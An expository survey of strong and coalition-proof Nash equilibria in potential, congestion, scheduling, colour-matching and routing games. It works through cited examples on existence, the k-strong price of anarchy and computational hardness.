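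The result depends on the assumptions. In an example from van Megen and colleagues, a player can gain from others using the same facility. Three players choose between f, which pays each user 4, 0 or 5 when it has one, two or three users, and g, which pays 4, 2 or 0. The only strong equilibrium has all three at f, with a potential of 9. The potential is highest, at 10, with one player at f and two at g, but they get 4, 2 and 2 and would each get 5 if all chose f. If crowding always hurts but players have different sets of facilities to choose from, every Nash equilibrium is still strong, though some don't maximise the potential. If a player may use several facilities at once, a strong equilibrium may not exist, because every finite potential game is equivalent to a game of that kind, including the prisoner's dilemma, which has no strong equilibrium.

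### Sorting the losses

Jobs of different lengths need another argument. Andelman and colleagues give an example with three identical machines. Two jobs of length 5 share one machine, and each of the other machines runs a job of length 4 and a job of length 3. The loads are 10, 7 and 7, and no owner can gain by moving alone. But the two 3s can move to the first machine while each 5 joins a different 4. The owners of the 5s then face a load of 9 instead of 10, and the owners of the 3s face 6 instead of 7. The owners of the 4s, who took no part, face 9 instead of 7.

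This game has a weighted potential based on the sum of the squared loads, and the joint move leaves that sum at 198. But the move does lower the list of everyone's costs, sorted from highest to lowest, from 10, 10, 7, 7, 7, 7 to 9, 9, 9, 9, 6, 6. One list is lower than another if it has the smaller number at the first place where they differ. Andelman and colleagues show that a schedule with the lowest possible sorted list of machine loads is stable against deviations by groups of any size, even when a job's length depends on the machine.

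*Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009) extends this to bottleneck congestion games. A player may use several facilities, as data does when it crosses several links of a network, and the player's cost is the highest cost among those facilities. Adding users never lowers a facility's cost. In these games, every improving joint deviation lowers the sorted list of costs.

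1. Let c be the highest cost that any member of the group paid before the move. Afterwards every member pays less than c.
2. An outsider's cost can rise only if a member has joined a facility that the outsider uses. If that facility now sets the outsider's cost, the member pays at least as much, so the outsider also pays less than c.
3. So nobody who paid c or more pays more than before, nobody new reaches c, and at least one member has dropped below it. The sorted list is lower.

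The list can't keep falling because there are finitely many profiles, so any run of joint moves ends at a strong equilibrium. Step 2 depends on the bottleneck rule. If a player's cost were the sum of its facilities' costs, as in ordinary congestion games, an outsider could share one facility with a newcomer and still have a much higher cost because of its other facilities. The argument also requires every member of the coalition to gain. With the three unit jobs, the move that helps only the idle player leaves the list unchanged at 2, 2, 1.

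Harks and colleagues also prove that, in a finite game, improving joint moves must always end if and only if each profile can be assigned a list of numbers that, once sorted, falls at every such move. Raising each entry to a high enough power and adding up the results turns the list into a single number that also falls. In the example with six jobs, cubes are enough, since the joint move lowers the sum of the cubed costs from 3,372 to 3,348. A potential that works for groups therefore exists whenever improving joint moves can't cycle, though it's generally not the one that matches single players' gains.

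### When it matters who else is there

Countries choosing an alliance care about which other countries are in it, as well as how many. Konishi and colleagues study this in what they call additive dyadic games. A player's payoff from an action is a private value for that action plus a separate benefit from each other player. This benefit depends on the two players and their actions, is the same for both, and may be negative. Some versions also give players different amounts of influence on others. Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett used a model of this kind to study how 17 European nations lined up in the Second World War. The potential adds up all the private values and counts each pair's benefit once, so every game in the class has a Nash equilibrium.

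The profile with the highest potential may not be 2-strong. In the four-player example from the previous section, two players left such a profile by moving together from a to b. The profile they reached, with all four on b, doesn't maximise the potential, but it is a strong equilibrium because everyone gets 2 there and nobody can get more than 1.5 on a.

#### Moving from one place to another

That pair could gain because its members benefit each other more on b than on a. Konishi and colleagues call a game uniform if any two players who share an action get the same benefit from each other whichever action it is. In a uniform game, when a group moves from one shared action to another, its total gain equals the change in P, as the previous section explained, so the group can't gain by leaving a potential maximiser.

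A profile that is stable against every group move from one action to another is a weak landscape equilibrium. Every uniform game has one, but other games in the class may not. In a two-player example, choosing a is worth 2 and choosing b is worth −3, but sharing a costs each player 2 and sharing b gives each of them 4. Both players choose a at the only Nash equilibrium and get 0. They can move to b together and get 1 each, but then either would return to a alone for 2. These are again prisoner's dilemma payoffs, here in a game with symmetric benefits.

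#### Landscape equilibrium

Moves in which people come together from different actions are harder to rule out. When two friends meet at a new action, both benefit, but P counts the benefit only once. Konishi and colleagues give a three-player game in which a pair breaks the only Nash equilibrium in this way, so no strong equilibrium exists. They therefore look at what they call gradual moves, in which everyone who arrives at an action comes from the same old action, though people who leave one action may go to several different ones. A landscape equilibrium is a profile that resists every gradual move.

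Every potential maximiser is provably a landscape equilibrium if the game is uniform and players on different actions don't affect one another.

1. Some action gains members and loses none. The people who arrive there could have made the move without the rest of the group and got the same payoffs. This is a move from one action to one other, and at a potential maximiser its members can't all gain.
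2. Every action that gains members also loses some. The moves then form closed circles, in which some players go from a to b, others from b to c, and so on back to a. Each circle would benefit its members even without the others, so consider just one. Members who travel together were together before, and members who travel separately were apart before and still are. The benefits among them don't change, so their total gain again equals the change in P.

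If there are only two actions, everyone who switches to one must come from the other, so every joint move is gradual and a potential maximiser is a strong equilibrium. The 46-player game with 86 pure equilibria, cited earlier, has two actions. The same research team used a two-action game of this kind to model how African countries divided between Western and Eastern paths of development after the war, and computed a strong equilibrium by maximising the potential.

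In a five-player example, play moves up through the different kinds of equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 are friends and would both prefer to be on b, but they dislike player 4, who is already there. Players 3 and 5 dislike each other, and player 3 would rather be on c and player 5 on a.

| Actions of players 1 to 5 | Payoffs | P | Resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, b, c | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | single switches |
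| b, b, a, b, c | 1.5, 1.5, 0, −2, 0 | 2 | also groups that all go from one action to one other |
| b, b, c, b, a | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −2, 0.5 | 3 | every group |

Player 1 would get 0.5 by going to b alone, but 1.5 by going there with player 2. After their move, player 3 would get −0.5 by going to c alone, because player 5 is there. If players 3 and 5 swap places, they avoid each other and each gains 0.5. Both joint moves raise P, but the first lowers player 4's payoff from 0 to −2, and player 4 has no better place to go.

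#### Where landscape equilibrium falls short

A landscape equilibrium can still fail when players on different actions deviate together. Konishi and colleagues give an example with twelve players and five actions, where two players who share an action are worth +1 to each other if they are friends and −1 if they are foes. The players form four groups of three friends. Four players, one from each group, are also friends with each other, and all other pairs are foes. If each group takes its own action, everyone gets 2 and P is 12, its highest value. Those four players can then move together to the fifth action and get 3 each. The other eight drop to 1 each, and P falls to 10. The new profile is a strong equilibrium, so this game too has a strong equilibrium that doesn't maximise P.

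A landscape equilibrium can also be bad for everybody. In one four-player game, the only Nash equilibrium has two players on a and two on b, and each gets 1.6. All four would get 2 on c, but moving there isn't gradual because it takes players from two different actions to one. Once there, any of them could get 2.6 by returning alone to their old action. The game has no strong equilibrium, because all four players would gain by leaving its only Nash equilibrium together.

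Difficulties also arise if players may stay out of the game altogether and get 0. In one example of this, three players decide whether to join a single activity. Player 1 pays 0.5 to join, and players 2 and 3 pay 2.5 each. Having both 1 and 2 there costs each of them 1, having both 1 and 3 there gives each of them 2, and having both 2 and 3 there gives each of them 3. At the only Nash equilibrium nobody joins. From there:

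- Players 2 and 3 join together and get 0.5 each.
- Player 1 now joins and gets 0.5, which lowers player 2 to −0.5.
- Player 2 leaves, which lowers player 3 to −0.5.
- Player 3 leaves, and player 1, alone at −0.5, leaves too.

From every profile, some player or pair can gain by deviating, so the game has no 2-strong equilibrium even though it has a potential. Konishi and colleagues show that a strong equilibrium does exist if players never harm each other and there are two actions besides staying out. If players never benefit each other, a potential maximiser is a landscape equilibrium. The paper leaves open whether a landscape equilibrium exists when players never harm each other but there are three or more such actions.

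When a game has several strong equilibria, the potential isn't a reliable way to choose between them. In a six-player example, dividing into three pairs and dividing into two groups of three are both strong equilibria. The pairs have the higher potential, 6 against 5.6. Lowering the benefit within each of those pairs from 2 to 1.85 leaves every player's ranking of the possible groups unchanged, but it reduces the potential of the pairs to 5.55, below that of the groups of three.

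### Making the groups' gains as small as possible

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, respond to these failures by no longer asking that the gains from joint moves vanish. They look for the joint plan that makes the largest such gain as small as possible. The plan may be a lottery over profiles, with one draw for all the players. For each permitted group, consider the joint strategy that would raise its members' expected payoffs the most on average, if the group committed to it before the draw while everyone else followed the plan. The plan's weakness is

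the largest value, over all permitted groups S and their joint strategies y, of (members' total expected gain from playing y) / (number of members of S).

A plan that minimises this weakness is a minimum average-strong equilibrium. One always exists, because the weakness varies continuously with the lottery's probabilities and must reach a minimum.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other gets 0. At mutual defection, the pair can gain 0.4 each by cooperating, and at mutual cooperation, either player can gain 0.4 by defecting. The best plan tosses a fair coin to choose which player defects while the other cooperates, so each expects 0.5. A player who instead always defects expects 0.6, as does each player if both always cooperate, so the largest average gain from deviating is 0.1, compared with 0.4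 at mutual defection or mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, which has a strong equilibrium, their method reached the better equilibrium, while all the standard learning procedures they compared it with reached the worse one.

Averaging gains across a group treats its members as if they could compensate each other. In the earlier example with six neighbours on the ring and a = 1.5, the two at the ends would block the switch to A, even though the six would gain 0.5 each on average. So this measure can count a profile as weak when no group would agree to leave it. If a profile's weakness is zero or less, no group can raise its total payoff, which is a stronger guarantee than strong equilibrium gives.

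Computing such a plan is hard in general. Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating one is NP-hard when the only permitted groups are single players. Finding a plan from which no single player gains by committing to another strategy is comparatively easy, because the plan need not be the best one.

The difficulty depends on the treewidth of a network that links two players whenever some player's payoff depends on both their choices. Treewidth measures how far the network is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and one less than the number of players if all players are linked to each other. If each player has at most A strategies and the treewidth is w, the algorithm's running time grows like A^(w+1) times the number of permitted groups and the number of rounds it runs. Under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, no method can avoid exponential growth in the treewidth.

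The algorithm simulates a contest between a planner, who picks profiles, and an opponent, who picks a group and a joint move for it. In each round, each side chooses what would have done best so far, with some random noise added, and the planner's average choice approaches the best plan. The treewidth matters because in each round the algorithm breaks the network into small overlapping sets of players, solves each set separately and fits the answers together.

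The algorithm needs little computation for the ring game. Each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of two neighbours, so the treewidth is at most 4 however long the ring is. With two strategies per player, the algorithm considers at most 32 combinations for any one set of players. Allowing every possible group to form would still take a lot of computation, because the number of groups doubles with each extra player, so the method suits large games in which only small groups can form.

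Liu and colleagues also consider the measure closest to strong equilibrium, the smallest gain within a group, under which a move counts only if every member benefits. Approximating the best plan by that measure is NP-hard even in games with few profiles and a treewidth of 2.

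## How much small groups improve the worst equilibrium

On the eight-player ring with a = 2.5, only the best equilibrium survives once pairs can act together. Usually, though, groups of a given size eliminate some poor equilibria but not others, so it matters how bad the worst remaining one can be.

### Measuring the shortfall

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best total payoff that any choice of strategies could produce to the total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. The k-strong price of anarchy uses the worst k-strong equilibrium instead. With k = 1 it is the ordinary price of anarchy, and with k equal to the number of players it is the strong price of anarchy. On the eight-player ring with a = 1.5, the best total is 24. For every k from 1 to 7, the worst k-strong equilibrium is all-B, which gives 16, so the ratio is 1.5. At k = 8 the ratio drops to 1.

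Papers define the ratio in different directions. Andelman and colleagues, who introduced the strong version, divide the worst equilibrium's cost by the lowest possible cost. Apt and colleagues work with payoffs and divide the best total by the worst equilibrium's total. Both ratios are at least 1, and higher is worse. Ferguson and colleagues divide the equilibrium's payoff by the best one, so their ratio is between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

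Raising k never adds an equilibrium, so it can only bring the ratio closer to 1 or leave it unchanged. The ratio is undefined for a game with no k-strong equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium can be poor because players can't arrange a joint move that would benefit them all, or because the move that would raise total welfare needs someone who would gain nothing from it. Andelman and colleagues explain that the strong price of anarchy excludes the loss from lack of coordination and keeps the loss from selfishness. Coordination can therefore recover much of the loss if the strong price of anarchy is much lower than the ordinary one, but will help little if the two are close.

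### Jobs and machines

Coordination matters most in their scheduling game when the machines are unrelated, meaning that a job's length can differ between machines. Each owner still wants to minimize the load on their job's machine, and a schedule is still measured by the highest load on any machine. These games may not have an exact potential, but play still settles, by the earlier argument from sorted loads.

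Suppose there are five jobs and five machines. Each job takes 0.01 hours on the machine with its own number and one hour on any other. The best schedule puts each job on its own machine, and the highest load is 0.01 hours. Suppose instead that job 1 runs on machine 5 and every other job runs on the machine numbered one below its own. Every machine then has a load of one hour. An owner who alone moved a job to its best machine would share that machine with another job and face a load of 1.01 hours, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Its highest load is 100 times that of the best schedule, and the ratio grows without bound as the 0.01 shrinks toward zero.

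Four owners acting together can't fix it. A member gains only on their own machine, and only if the job now running there leaves. The group must therefore include that job's owner, then the owner of the job blocking that one, and so on until it includes all five. For any number of machines m, groups of m − 1 leave the ratio unbounded, and in this game the group of all m brings it down to 1. The ring with a between 1 and 2 has the same pattern, but the loss there is at most a factor of 2.

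Andelman and colleagues show that the worst strong price of anarchy over all games with m unrelated machines is at least m and at most 2m − 1. For two machines it is exactly 2. They prove the upper bound for two machines as follows. Let T be the highest load in the best schedule, and suppose a strong equilibrium has a heavier machine with load H and a lighter one with load L.

1. L is at most T. If both loads were above T, all the owners would gain by moving together to the best schedule, where nobody pays more than T.
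2. Suppose some job on the heavier machine would run faster on the lighter one. It would take at most T there, because every job takes at most T in the best schedule. Its owner doesn't want to move, so H is at most L + T, which is at most 2T.
3. Otherwise every job on the heavier machine is already where it runs fastest. The best schedule has to fit at least that much work on two machines with loads of at most T, so H is again at most 2T.

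Only step 1 uses a coalition. Without that step, nothing limits L, and the ratio can be as bad as in the example above. With more machines, the argument applies along a chain of them, and each link can add another T.

The lower bound comes from games in which one owner has no reason to join a move that would help the others. Suppose there are three machines and each job can run on only two of them. Job 1 takes 1 on machine 1 or machine 3, job 2 takes 2 on machine 2 or 1 on machine 1, and job 3 takes 3 on machine 3 or 1 on machine 2. If each job runs on the machine with its own number, the loads are 1, 2 and 3. All three loads would be 1 if job 1 moved to machine 3, job 2 to machine 1 and job 3 to machine 2. But job 1 already has a load of 1, so its owner gains nothing from moving. If job 1 stays, job 2 would still face a load of 2 on machine 1, and if job 2 stays, job 3 would still face a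 load of 3 on machine 2. Therefore no group can move so that all its members gain, although the highest load is three times the best possible.

#### Groups of limited size

For groups of at most k owners among n, the ratio can be at least n/(2k) even with two machines. Suppose there are 100 small jobs and one big job, and k = 5. Each small job takes 1 on machine 1 and 0.01 on machine 2. The big job takes 10 on machine 1 and slightly more than 105 on machine 2. With the big job on machine 1 and the small ones on machine 2, the highest load is 10. If the jobs are the other way round, each small job has a load of 100 and would have a higher one if it moved to machine 2. The big job would have a load of 110 if it moved alone, so its owner gains only if at least five small jobs leave machine 1 at the same time. That takes six owners, so groups of five can't escape this assignment, which has a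 ratio of about 10.5. If groups of six can form, the big job and five small ones swap machines, and the remaining small jobs follow one at a time.

The upper bound is of order n × m²/k. It applies only when k is at least m, because the unbounded example may apply to smaller groups. The lower and upper bounds on the worst ratio are far apart, at about 5 and 89 for two machines, 101 jobs and groups of ten.

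#### When the machines are identical

If each job takes the same time on every machine, the ordinary price of anarchy is at most 2, and allowing groups to deviate doesn't improve this bound. Suppose there are three machines, three jobs of length 1 and three of length 1/3. The best schedule puts one long job and one short job on each machine, for a load of 4/3. In a bad schedule, one long job runs alone, the other two share a machine with a load of 2, and the three short jobs share the third machine with a load of 1. A long job on the machine with load 2 can gain only if some short jobs make room for it. A short job gains by leaving only if both long jobs move to its machine, which would put them together again. The schedule is therefore a strong equilibrium, with a maximum load 1.5 times the best. With m machines, the same construction gives a ratio of 2/(1 + 1/m), which approaches 2 as m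 grows, and all of this loss comes from selfishness rather than a lack of coordination.

### Matching colours on a network

In the game that Apt and colleagues study, players get 1 for each neighbour with the same colour, and the ordinary price of anarchy is infinite on any network. Suppose each player has a private colour that nobody else has, and one colour is available to everybody. If all players choose their private colours, they all get 0, and nobody gains by switching alone. This is no longer an equilibrium when pairs can switch together, because two linked players who switch to the common colour get 1 each.

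With n players and deviations by groups of up to k, where k is at least 2, the highest total payoff is at most 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) times the total payoff at any k-strong equilibrium.

1. Take any k players and imagine them switching together to their colours in the best profile. Somebody doesn't gain. That player's present payoff is therefore at least the number of other members they would match.
2. Set that player aside and repeat with the remaining k − 1, then k − 2, and so on. This counts every match between two members once, when the first of them steps aside. So the group's present total is at least the number of matches inside the group in the best profile.
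3. Average over all groups of k. A player belongs to a fraction k/n of them, and both ends of a link belong to a fraction k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). The best total is twice the number of matching links, and rearranging gives the bound.

Apt and colleagues also give games whose ratio is 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) − 1, so the bound is nearly exact. The worst case with 20 players is as follows.

| Largest group | Best total divided by worst equilibrium's total |
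|---|---|
| 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 37 to 38 |
| 3 | 18 to 19 |
| 5 | 8.5 to 9.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 to 4.2 |
| 20 | exactly 2 |

The ratio of 37 comes from a game with two hubs, linked to each other and to each of the 18 other players. Each player gets 1 for every link on which both ends choose the same color. The hubs can choose red or green, and the others can choose blue or green. If everyone chooses green, all 37 links match and the total is 74. If the hubs choose red and the others blue, only the link between the hubs matches, and the total is 2. No two players can both gain by switching to green together. The two hubs would still get 1 each, a hub that switched with one other player would also still get 1, and two of the others would get nothing because they aren't linked. Both hubs and one other player can gain by switching together, since each would get 2, and everyone else would then want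 to follow.

A strong equilibrium can lose half the best total, even with only four players on a ring. Suppose three of them can choose red or green, and the fourth can choose only red. If everyone chooses red, each player matches both neighbors and gets 2, for a total of 8. If the three choose green instead, the middle one already gets 2 and can't gain by switching. Without the middle player, the other two would each have one match on red, the same as they have on green. All three choosing green is therefore a strong equilibrium, with a total of 4. Five separate copies give a 20-player game with the same proportional loss.

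The largest drops in the table come at small k, but they don't carry over to larger populations. With a thousand players and groups of up to 20, the worst ratio is still between 104 and 106. The ratio stays below a fixed number only if groups grow in proportion to the population.

### When everyone wants the same outcome

In a common-interest game no player is at odds with another, so all the loss comes from lack of coordination, and it vanishes when everyone can act together. Ferguson and colleagues ask how much of it groups of intermediate size can remove. Their bound uses an average. Let W be the common payoff, and suppose play is at a k-strong equilibrium. No group of j players, with j at most k, can raise W by switching to its part of the best profile. So W at the equilibrium is at least the average of W over all such switches by groups of j. Suppose that in some class of games this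 average is always at least

λ × (best W) − μ × (present W).

Then the present W is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the best W. Ferguson and colleagues call a game with such numbers coalitionally smooth. Each group size j up to k has its own pair of numbers and its own bound. The largest size often, but not always, gives the best bound.

Covering games illustrate the effect of averaging. Each agent, such as a surveillance drone, chooses a set of tasks to cover, and a task's value counts once if at least one agent covers it. N is the total value of the tasks that only the best profile covers, E is the value of those that only the equilibrium covers, and B is the value of those that both cover. Suppose a random group of j of the n agents switches to the best profile.

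- Each task in N becomes covered with probability at least j/n.
- Each task in E becomes uncovered with probability at most j/n.
- A task in B becomes uncovered only if the agent covering it now switches and the agent who would cover it in the best profile doesn't. The probability is at most j(n − j)/(n(n − 1)).

At a k-strong equilibrium the average change can't be positive, so N is at most E + B × (n − j)/(n − 1). With j = k, the best W is at most 2 − (k − 1)/(n − 1) times its value at the equilibrium. For 20 agents, this bound is 2 when agents act alone and falls by 1/19 with each extra member allowed in a group.

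This bound is exact because some games reach it. In one such game, each of 20 agents can stay or switch. For every ordered pair of agents, there is a task worth 1 that the first covers by staying and the second by switching. By switching, each agent also covers a separate task worth 20 − k. If m agents switch from the profile where all stay, they lose tasks worth m(20 − m) and gain tasks worth m(20 − k), so the total value covered changes by m(m − k). This change is zero or negative for groups of up to k agents and positive for larger groups.

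With 20 agents, the guaranteed fraction of the best payoff rises from 1/2 with no collaboration to 1 with full collaboration, the endpoints that Ferguson and colleagues report. Each increase in group size adds more than the last, so groups of two guarantee only 0.51, while groups of ten guarantee 0.66 and groups of nineteen 0.95. Small groups therefore help much less here than in the colour game, where the guarantee without collaboration is far lower.

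The worst case has to be computed numerically for other ways of valuing tasks, such as when a second agent on a task adds value or too many agents get in each other's way. Ferguson and colleagues label each task with three counts: the agents who choose it only in the equilibrium, only in the best profile, and in both. With 20 agents there are 1,770 possible labels, however many tasks and options the game has. They then solve a linear program with one constraint per label to find the exact worst case for each k. They also find that a designer can often improve the guarantee by having groups maximise something other than the true common payoff.

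#### What larger groups cost

Larger groups take longer to make decisions. Ferguson and colleagues analyse a procedure in which every group of k takes a turn, tries all its joint options and keeps the best. If each of n agents has m options, the procedure stops at a k-strong equilibrium after a number of comparisons of order at most

m^n × (m/(m − 1))^k.

With ten options per agent, going from single agents to groups of five multiplies the bound by only about 1.5. But m^n is the number of profiles in the game, so even for agents acting alone, the bound is no better than trying every profile.

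Their simulation has 25 agents, each with up to ten options, and 100 resources with random values. At each step, a random group of exactly k agents, with k from 1 to 5, switches to its best joint choice. Over 100 runs, larger groups reached higher payoffs, both during the runs and at the end. Smaller groups reached moderate payoffs with fewer comparisons. Five agents with ten options each must compare 100,000 joint choices per decision, against ten for a single agent.

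### When the potential tracks welfare

If the potential is close to total welfare, the potential maximiser is a good Nash equilibrium. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) shows that the worst strong equilibrium then can't be much worse. Suppose payoffs are never negative and the potential P is always at least λ times and at most μ times the total payoff. The potential maximiser then achieves at least λ/μ of the best total, and every strong equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of it. The argument removes players one at a time, as in the colour game.

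1. All players could switch to the best profile together. At a strong equilibrium somebody doesn't gain. Call that player 1.
2. Everyone except player 1 could switch. Again somebody doesn't gain. Call that player 2, and continue until everybody has a number.
3. Each player's present payoff is therefore at least what they would get if they and everyone with a higher number switched. That payoff is at least the rise in P when this player is the last of them to switch, because the rise equals the player's gain and the payoff before it wasn't negative.
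4. These rises add up to P at the best profile minus P now. So the present total is at least λ times the best total minus μ times the present total.

In the ring game and the colour game, P is half the total, so λ and μ are both 1/2 and the guarantee is 1/3. The guarantee improves to λ, which is 1/2 here, when no player hurts anyone else by taking part. Apt and colleagues found the same factor of 2.

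Bachrach and colleagues apply this to games in which people divide their effort among friendships, and each pair shares the value it creates. Take four people in a line, each with one unit of effort. The two outer friendships are worth 1 whatever anyone does. The middle one is worth an arbitrarily large amount if both partners put all their effort into it, and nothing otherwise. If the middle two put their effort into the outer friendships, neither gains by changing alone, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. But both gain by changing together, so this outcome is not a strong equilibrium. Every strong equilibrium in this class of games achieves at least 1/3 of the best total, or 1/2 if more effort never lowers a friendship's value.

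Games where users split the cost of shared facilities are similar. Suppose 20 people share a road that costs 20 to maintain, while an equally good road costing 1 stands empty. Each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after moving alone, so nobody moves, and the group spends 20 times what it needs to. Two people moving together would pay 0.5 each. With n players the price of anarchy can be as high as n, but Epstein, Feldman and Mansour showed earlier, and Bachrach and colleagues rederive, that every strong equilibrium costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the lowest cost. This bound, about 3.6 for 20 players, equals the worst-case ratio for the best Nash equilibrium.

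These guarantees assume that groups of every size can form, including the whole population. They also give no bound if the game has no strong equilibrium, which can happen even in small cost-sharing games. For that case, Bachrach and colleagues study play that never settles, in which random groups, usually small ones, keep switching to whatever maximises their members' total payoff. Members can compensate each other. The population's long-run average total payoff is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the best possible total, divided by the same sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

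### Where groups don't help

In a linear congestion game, each user's cost for a facility is proportional to the number of users. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, show that the price of anarchy for total cost is 5/2. When n players all travel between the same two points of a network, it is slightly lower, at most (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), and *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* proves that some games reach this bound.

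Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair's *Strong and Pareto Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2009) studies how coalitions change the worst case. If players have different options, it stays at 5/2, as a game on a tree shows. The tree has its root at the top and a facility at every point. Each link belongs to one player, who must use the facility at its upper or lower end. The player's cost is that facility's rate times its number of users. For several levels every point branches in two, and the rate falls by a third from each level to the next. Below that, each branch continues as a long chain. The first facility in a chain has the same rate as the one above it. The rate then halves at every step, except that the last two facilities have the same rate.

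Suppose everyone uses the upper end. In the branching part, each player shares with one other and pays twice the rate. A player who moved down alone would be the third user at two-thirds of the rate, and so would pay the same. Players entering or inside a chain also break even by moving down alone. If everyone moved down together, nearly everyone would gain, but the players at the bottom of the chains would pay what they pay now.

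In any group that might move, some member has the link furthest from the root. The players using the facility below that link are further down still, so they aren't in the group and they stay. That member breaks even by moving and has no reason to agree, so the profile is a strong equilibrium. With long chains, its total cost is 2.41 times the lowest possible with five branching levels and 2.48 times with ten, and the ratio approaches 5/2.

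Making players less selfish doesn't reliably improve the worst equilibrium either. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024), which develops linear programs to bound the k-strong price of anarchy in congestion games, cites earlier findings that altruism can raise the price of anarchy. Players who care about the total cost may still be stuck in a poor equilibrium if each can change only their own strategy.

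### Finding the joint move

All these ratios describe profiles that no permitted group can improve on. Players at a worse profile have to find a joint move that gets them out, which can be hard. Hoefer and Skopalik prove in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria* that testing whether a profile of a congestion game is k-strong is co-NP-hard (as hard to solve as an NP-hard problem) for every k ≥ 2, even with only two players.

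Their proof uses two drivers on a route of many legs, with two parallel roads on each leg. If both take the main road on a leg, each needs M minutes. If they split up, the one on the main road saves some whole number of minutes, different for each leg, and the one on the side road loses the same number. Splitting up on an ordinary leg therefore only shifts time from one driver to the other. Splitting up on the last leg saves a little time in total, but one driver saves slightly more than b minutes while the other loses slightly less than b. Both can gain only if they can shift exactly b minutes back on the other legs. Finding such legs means choosing numbers from a list, adding some and subtracting others, to reach a given total. With 30 legs, each driver has about a billion routes.

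In the colour game, the difficulty comes instead from the number of possible groups. Apt and colleagues build games in which k players can gain together only if they are all linked to each other, so testing a profile means searching the network for such a cluster. A computer can check every group when k is small and fixed, but the test is co-NP-complete when k is part of the input.

Testing is much easier in crowding games where each player uses a single facility, even if players' costs at the same facility differ. As with the bees and migrants, a group can gain by leaving a Nash equilibrium only if its members exchange places, but when costs differ, such an exchange can benefit all of them. Hoefer and Skopalik give a fast method for finding the exchange, and one joint move is enough to turn any Nash equilibrium into a strong one.

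### Gains at other players' expense

A group's gain can leave everyone else worse off and lower the total payoff. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, find this in a traffic simulation. Fifteen cars make the same trip by either a shorter or a longer route. Ten are autonomous and can coordinate, and five have human drivers who can't. When all fifteen take the shorter route, no car gains by switching alone, and total travel time is as low as possible.

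The two routes meet at a traffic light that adapts to demand. If at least two cars take the longer route, its green phase grows from 19 to 31 seconds, and the shorter route's shrinks from 21 to 9. Three of the autonomous cars can therefore gain by switching to the longer route together. Their travel times fall from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. But the average for the ten autonomous cars rises from 48 to 57 seconds, and one that stayed on the shorter route takes 77 seconds instead of 27. The human drivers also lose time.

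Such a club can form only if the light is adaptive. If the phases are fixed, the last member to drive through is no faster behind the others than it would be alone on the longer route, where the road would be empty. Since it wouldn't gain by taking that route alone, it wouldn't gain by joining the club. With adaptive lights, Psarou and colleagues found clubs in 244 combinations of light settings and traffic mix, all on this one small network.

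The price of anarchy doesn't capture this kind of damage because it depends only on the worst equilibrium, and here the possibility of coalitions removes the best one. Of the 1,024 joint choices open to the ten autonomous cars, only two are strong equilibria. In one of them, four cars use the longer route and the ten average 54 seconds, six more than when they all drove the shorter route and could not form coalitions.

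## Agreements that hold without enforcement: coalition-proof equilibrium

A strong equilibrium has to withstand every joint deviation that benefits everyone taking part, including deviations that the participants would themselves abandon. That standard makes sense if a group can sign a contract, but if its members can only talk, some of those deviations are not credible. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any agreement they reach has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the people who made it have no reason to break it. It must at least be a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise some player would break it alone. A group may also have a plausible plan to leave a Nash equilibrium together, and the paper requires that plan to be self-enforcing too.

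The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because two players who expect to defect would gain by switching to cooperation together. But either would then gain by going back to defecting. If neither can bind the other, then even after agreeing to cooperate they should still expect mutual defection, so mutual defection is coalition-proof.

Cartels have the same problem. Suppose two firms each produce 3 or 4 units, and the price is 12 minus the total. At 4 units each, both earn 16. At 3 units each, both earn 18, but a firm that goes back to 4 while the other stays at 3 earns 20. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, applied coalition-proof equilibrium to competing producers like these and to firms that try to keep rivals out of a market.

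### The definition, by number of players

The definition is recursive, so the coalition-proof equilibria of a game depend on those of smaller games. For any group, fixing the outsiders' strategies gives a smaller game played by the members, as before. *A theory of coalition-proofness and its applications* (Shinohara, 2020) states the definition for pure strategies this way.

1. With one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy gives that player more.
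2. With two players, a profile is self-enforcing if each player's strategy is the best one given the other's, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing profile gives both players more.
3. With three players, a profile is self-enforcing if each player's strategy is the best one given the other two, and each pair's strategies are coalition-proof in the two-player game that remains when the third player's strategy is fixed. It is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile gives all three players more.
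4. With more players, a profile is self-enforcing if the strategies of every group short of the whole population are coalition-proof in that group's smaller game. The final comparison is the same as before.

In a two-player game, the only smaller groups are single players, so the self-enforcing profiles are exactly the Nash equilibria. The coalition-proof equilibria are therefore the Nash equilibria for which no other Nash equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff. With the 4/1/0 payoffs, hare-hare is not coalition-proof because stag-stag is also a Nash equilibrium and gives both hunters more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof because mutual cooperation, which would give both players more, isn't a Nash equilibrium.

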